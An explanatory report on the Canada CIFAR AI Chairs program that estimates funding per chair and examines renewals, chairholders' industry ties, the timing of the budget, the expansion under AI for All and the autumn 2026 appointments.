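CIFAR funds chairholders through the institutes. In Alberta, at least some of the money also goes through the university. Amii invested $15 million in the university during the strategy's first phase, before the $30 million recruitment campaign, according to Education News Canada (2025).

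The $30 million averages $1.2 million for each of the 25 recruits that the University of Alberta reported. This average does not show how much a chair is worth, because some of the recruits may not hold one. Amii (2026) called the whole sum a "research investment", but it is unclear how much of it funded chairs and how much covered other costs of hiring and setting up new professors.

### How large an award is

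CIFAR's announcements name the chairholders but not the amount each receives, and no figure for any individual chair appears to have been published. Dividing the announced totals by the number of chairs gives a rough estimate of the amount per chair. BC Children's Hospital's *Dr. Sara Mostafavi named to inaugural cohort of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* gives the total for the first cohort, ISED gives the first-phase budget, and Davidson gives the May 2026 total.

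| Money | Chairs | Average per chair | Per year, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million, first cohort, 2018 | 29 | $1,034,000 | $207,000 |
| $86.5 million, first-phase budget | 105 | $824,000 | $165,000 |
| $24 million, May 2026 | 42 | $571,000 | $114,000 |

The $824,000 average comes from dividing a budget for several years by the number of chairs on a single day, 31 March 2021. Some of those chairs had started in 2018 and others much later, so they had not all used five years of funding. The average also depends heavily on the date chosen. The Logic's *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* gave the same $86.5 million budget when the program had only 46 chairs, which would make the average $1.88 million.

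The $571,000 average may not reflect five full years of funding per chair. The $24 million paid for renewals as well as new chairs, and some renewed chairholders still had time left in their first term, so their renewals may have needed less new money.

The best estimate of an award is about $1 million per chair over five years, based on the first cohort, because the total was announced specifically for those 29 chairs. CIFAR may still have given some of them more than others. The lower average in May 2026 could be due to smaller awards or to the early renewals.

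### How renewal works

CIFAR has not published a renewal procedure. A chair's institute probably proposes the renewal, since it made the original nomination and distributes the money. The Logic reported in April 2023 that CIFAR and the Vector Institute had renewed seven chairs for another five years, the first renewals of the strategy's second phase. CIFAR did not identify the panel that reviewed them, so it is unclear whether the advisory committee reviews chairs again at renewal.

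It is also unclear whether the reviewers judge the research done during the first term, the plans for the second, or both. CIFAR asked renewed chairholders about the effect of the funding and their hopes for the next term, but the interviews were for a news article and the questions may have had nothing to do with the review.

Renewals have become common. Amii (2025) announced five in April 2025, and CIFAR's lists for October 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 contain another 36. CIFAR does not publish the number of refusals for either renewals or new nominations, so we can't tell how hard it is to get a renewal.

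CIFAR has not announced a limit on the number of terms. The question has hardly arisen yet, because someone appointed in December 2018 would not need a third term until December 2028.

The second term can begin before the first five years are over. In May 2026, Danica Sutherland's and Marlos Machado's renewals came almost exactly on time, but Linglong Kong's came after about three and a half years. Hemmadi reported that the terms in the May 2026 group run to 2031. If that applies to Kong, the two terms will last about eight and a half years in total, not ten. CIFAR may have renewed some chairs early because it was committing the last of its budget and did not know whether there would be more funding.

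### Moving, taking leave and leaving

CIFAR does not appear to have published rules for chairholders who change university, take leave or resign. A chairholder could probably move between two Canadian universities without losing the chair, since each institute already supports people at several universities. Moving would be harder if the new university wanted the professor to join a different institute, because the money comes through the institute that nominated them.

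A chairholder who moves full time to a foreign university or a company would no longer hold a post at a Canadian university, which is a basic condition of the program. The chair would presumably end, but it is unclear who keeps the unspent money or what happens to students paid from it. It is also unclear whether CIFAR extends the five-year term for parental or medical leave. Without an extension, a year's leave would use up a fifth of the term.

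### Paid work in industry

Chairholders can work for companies during their term. CIFAR renewed the chair of Aishwarya Agrawal, whom it lists with both DeepMind and the Université de Montréal. There is no published limit on the hours they can spend on company work, and no published requirement to tell CIFAR about it. Universities may have their own rules.

Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia is a harder case. CIFAR renewed Clune's chair in May 2026, shortly after Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup trying to develop AI that can improve itself. Hemmadi reported that investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round. A founder usually has a much larger financial stake than a professor with a part-time job at a company, and may have less time for students. A publicly funded salary supplement is also harder to justify for a founder, although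 we don't know whether Clune receives one.

There is still a reasonable case for the renewal. The program exists to keep leading researchers in Canada, and many of them could start companies. If CIFAR refused to renew founders, some might give up their university posts, and their students would lose a supervisor. The federal government also wants researchers to start companies. According to University Affairs, its 2026 strategy includes $130 million for commercialization at the three institutes, partly to support founders. Whether the renewal was a good decision depends mostly on how much time Clune still gives to the university, which is not public.

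The Logic reported in 2023 that some Canadian technology executives feared too much of the benefit of funding researchers would go to the foreign firms that hire them. People involved in the strategy replied that it was training enough talent for everyone.

ISED found that members of the institutes supervised 1,431 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2020–21, up from 504 three years earlier. This growth only partly addresses the executives' complaint, because the figures don't show how many trainees went on to work for Canadian companies. CIFAR and the institutes later made a similar complaint in a July 2025 letter to the government, writing that Canadian inventions and the people behind them "frequently leave the country", according to paNOW. They blamed a lack of support for new companies, not the funding of researchers.

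### Five-year terms and the end of the budget

In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes requested $434 million, including $186 million for the chairs. The request also covered startups and commercialization. In their letter, they warned that Canada would be unable to recruit researchers through the program after 31 March 2026.

The length of the terms probably explains the date in the letter. The program's ten-year budget began in the 2021–22 fiscal year and ends on 31 March 2031, exactly five years after that date, so any five-year chair that started later would run past the end of the budget.

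The autumn 2025 federal budget did not include the $186 million. In January 2026 a spokesperson for Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said the government was considering the program's future as part of its new AI strategy. CIFAR announced the last $24 million on 21 May, seven weeks after the supposed deadline. The warning may still have been right, since CIFAR may have approved the chairs earlier and started their terms by 1 April.

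CIFAR's Elissa Strome told Hemmadi that all current chairs had funding until at least March 2027. The newest terms run to 2031. Strome argued that there was "no gap", because an extension during that fiscal year would arrive in time to renew the chairs that expired first. But that applied only to existing chairs, and CIFAR had no funding left for new ones until the government published AI for All two weeks later, on 4 June.

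Chairs have outlasted a funding period before. ISED dates the first phase of the strategy to 2017–2022, but a five-year chair awarded in December 2018 would have run until late 2023. The government announced the second phase in April 2021, well before the first terms ended. CIFAR has not explained what would happen to chairholders mid-term if the government did not provide more money.

### How many chairs AI for All adds

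The planned rise from 143 chairs to nearly 200 is an increase of up to 57. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported funding for "roughly 70 more" appointments. Adding 70 to 143 gives 213, which exceeds the planned total.

The two figures probably have different starting points. CIFAR and the institutes counted 126 chairs in July 2025, and adding 70 gives 196. Ryan, writing for the website Academic Jobs, also describes an increase from about 130 to nearly 200. If this is right, the 70 includes some chairs that CIFAR had already announced by May 2026, and the program will grow by only about 55 from its current size.

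The government might instead plan to appoint 70 more chairholders and expect some existing ones to leave. If 13 or more left, the total would again be 200 or slightly less. The first explanation is more likely because it matches an earlier count and does not require predicting departures. In either case, "nearly 200" is the better figure for the program's planned size.

Neither University Affairs nor McLauchlan gives a separate sum for the chairs, so it is unclear whether the government granted the full $186 million. Funding 200 chairs for one five-year term would cost between $114 million and $165 million at the two lower averages calculated above. Most of that would go to renewing existing chairs rather than adding new ones.

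### The autumn 2026 appointments

University announcements identify five of the six new chairholders of autumn 2026: Eva Portelance, David Meger, AJung Moon, Peter West and Martin Ester. West and Ester, both in British Columbia, were announced in October in UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Peter West named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026) and Simon Fraser University's *AI pioneer Martin Ester named Canada CIFAR AI Chair* (2026). Ester works on precision medicine. The five names fit within a single group of six, which supports the view that HEC Montréal and McGill University were describing the same appointments.

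At least three of the six belong to Mila, which had received no new chairs in May. McGill describes Meger as an associate member of Mila, so a chair there does not seem to require core membership.

HEC Montréal and McGill both link the program's funding to the new strategy, AI for All. If the new chairs last five years, they will run until autumn 2031, several months after the previous budget ends, so they seem to be the first chairs to depend on the new strategy's money. Neither university mentions a change to the length of the term or the permitted uses of the funding.

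McGill also reported the renewal of Timothy O'Donnell, a linguist, which CIFAR had already announced in May. There is no published explanation for the repetition. A second renewal within six months would make little sense with five-year terms, so McGill was most likely reporting the May renewal late, alongside its two new chairs. Its headline mentions only two researchers, which suggests that O'Donnell's renewal was not the main news. The two announcements should therefore count as one renewal.
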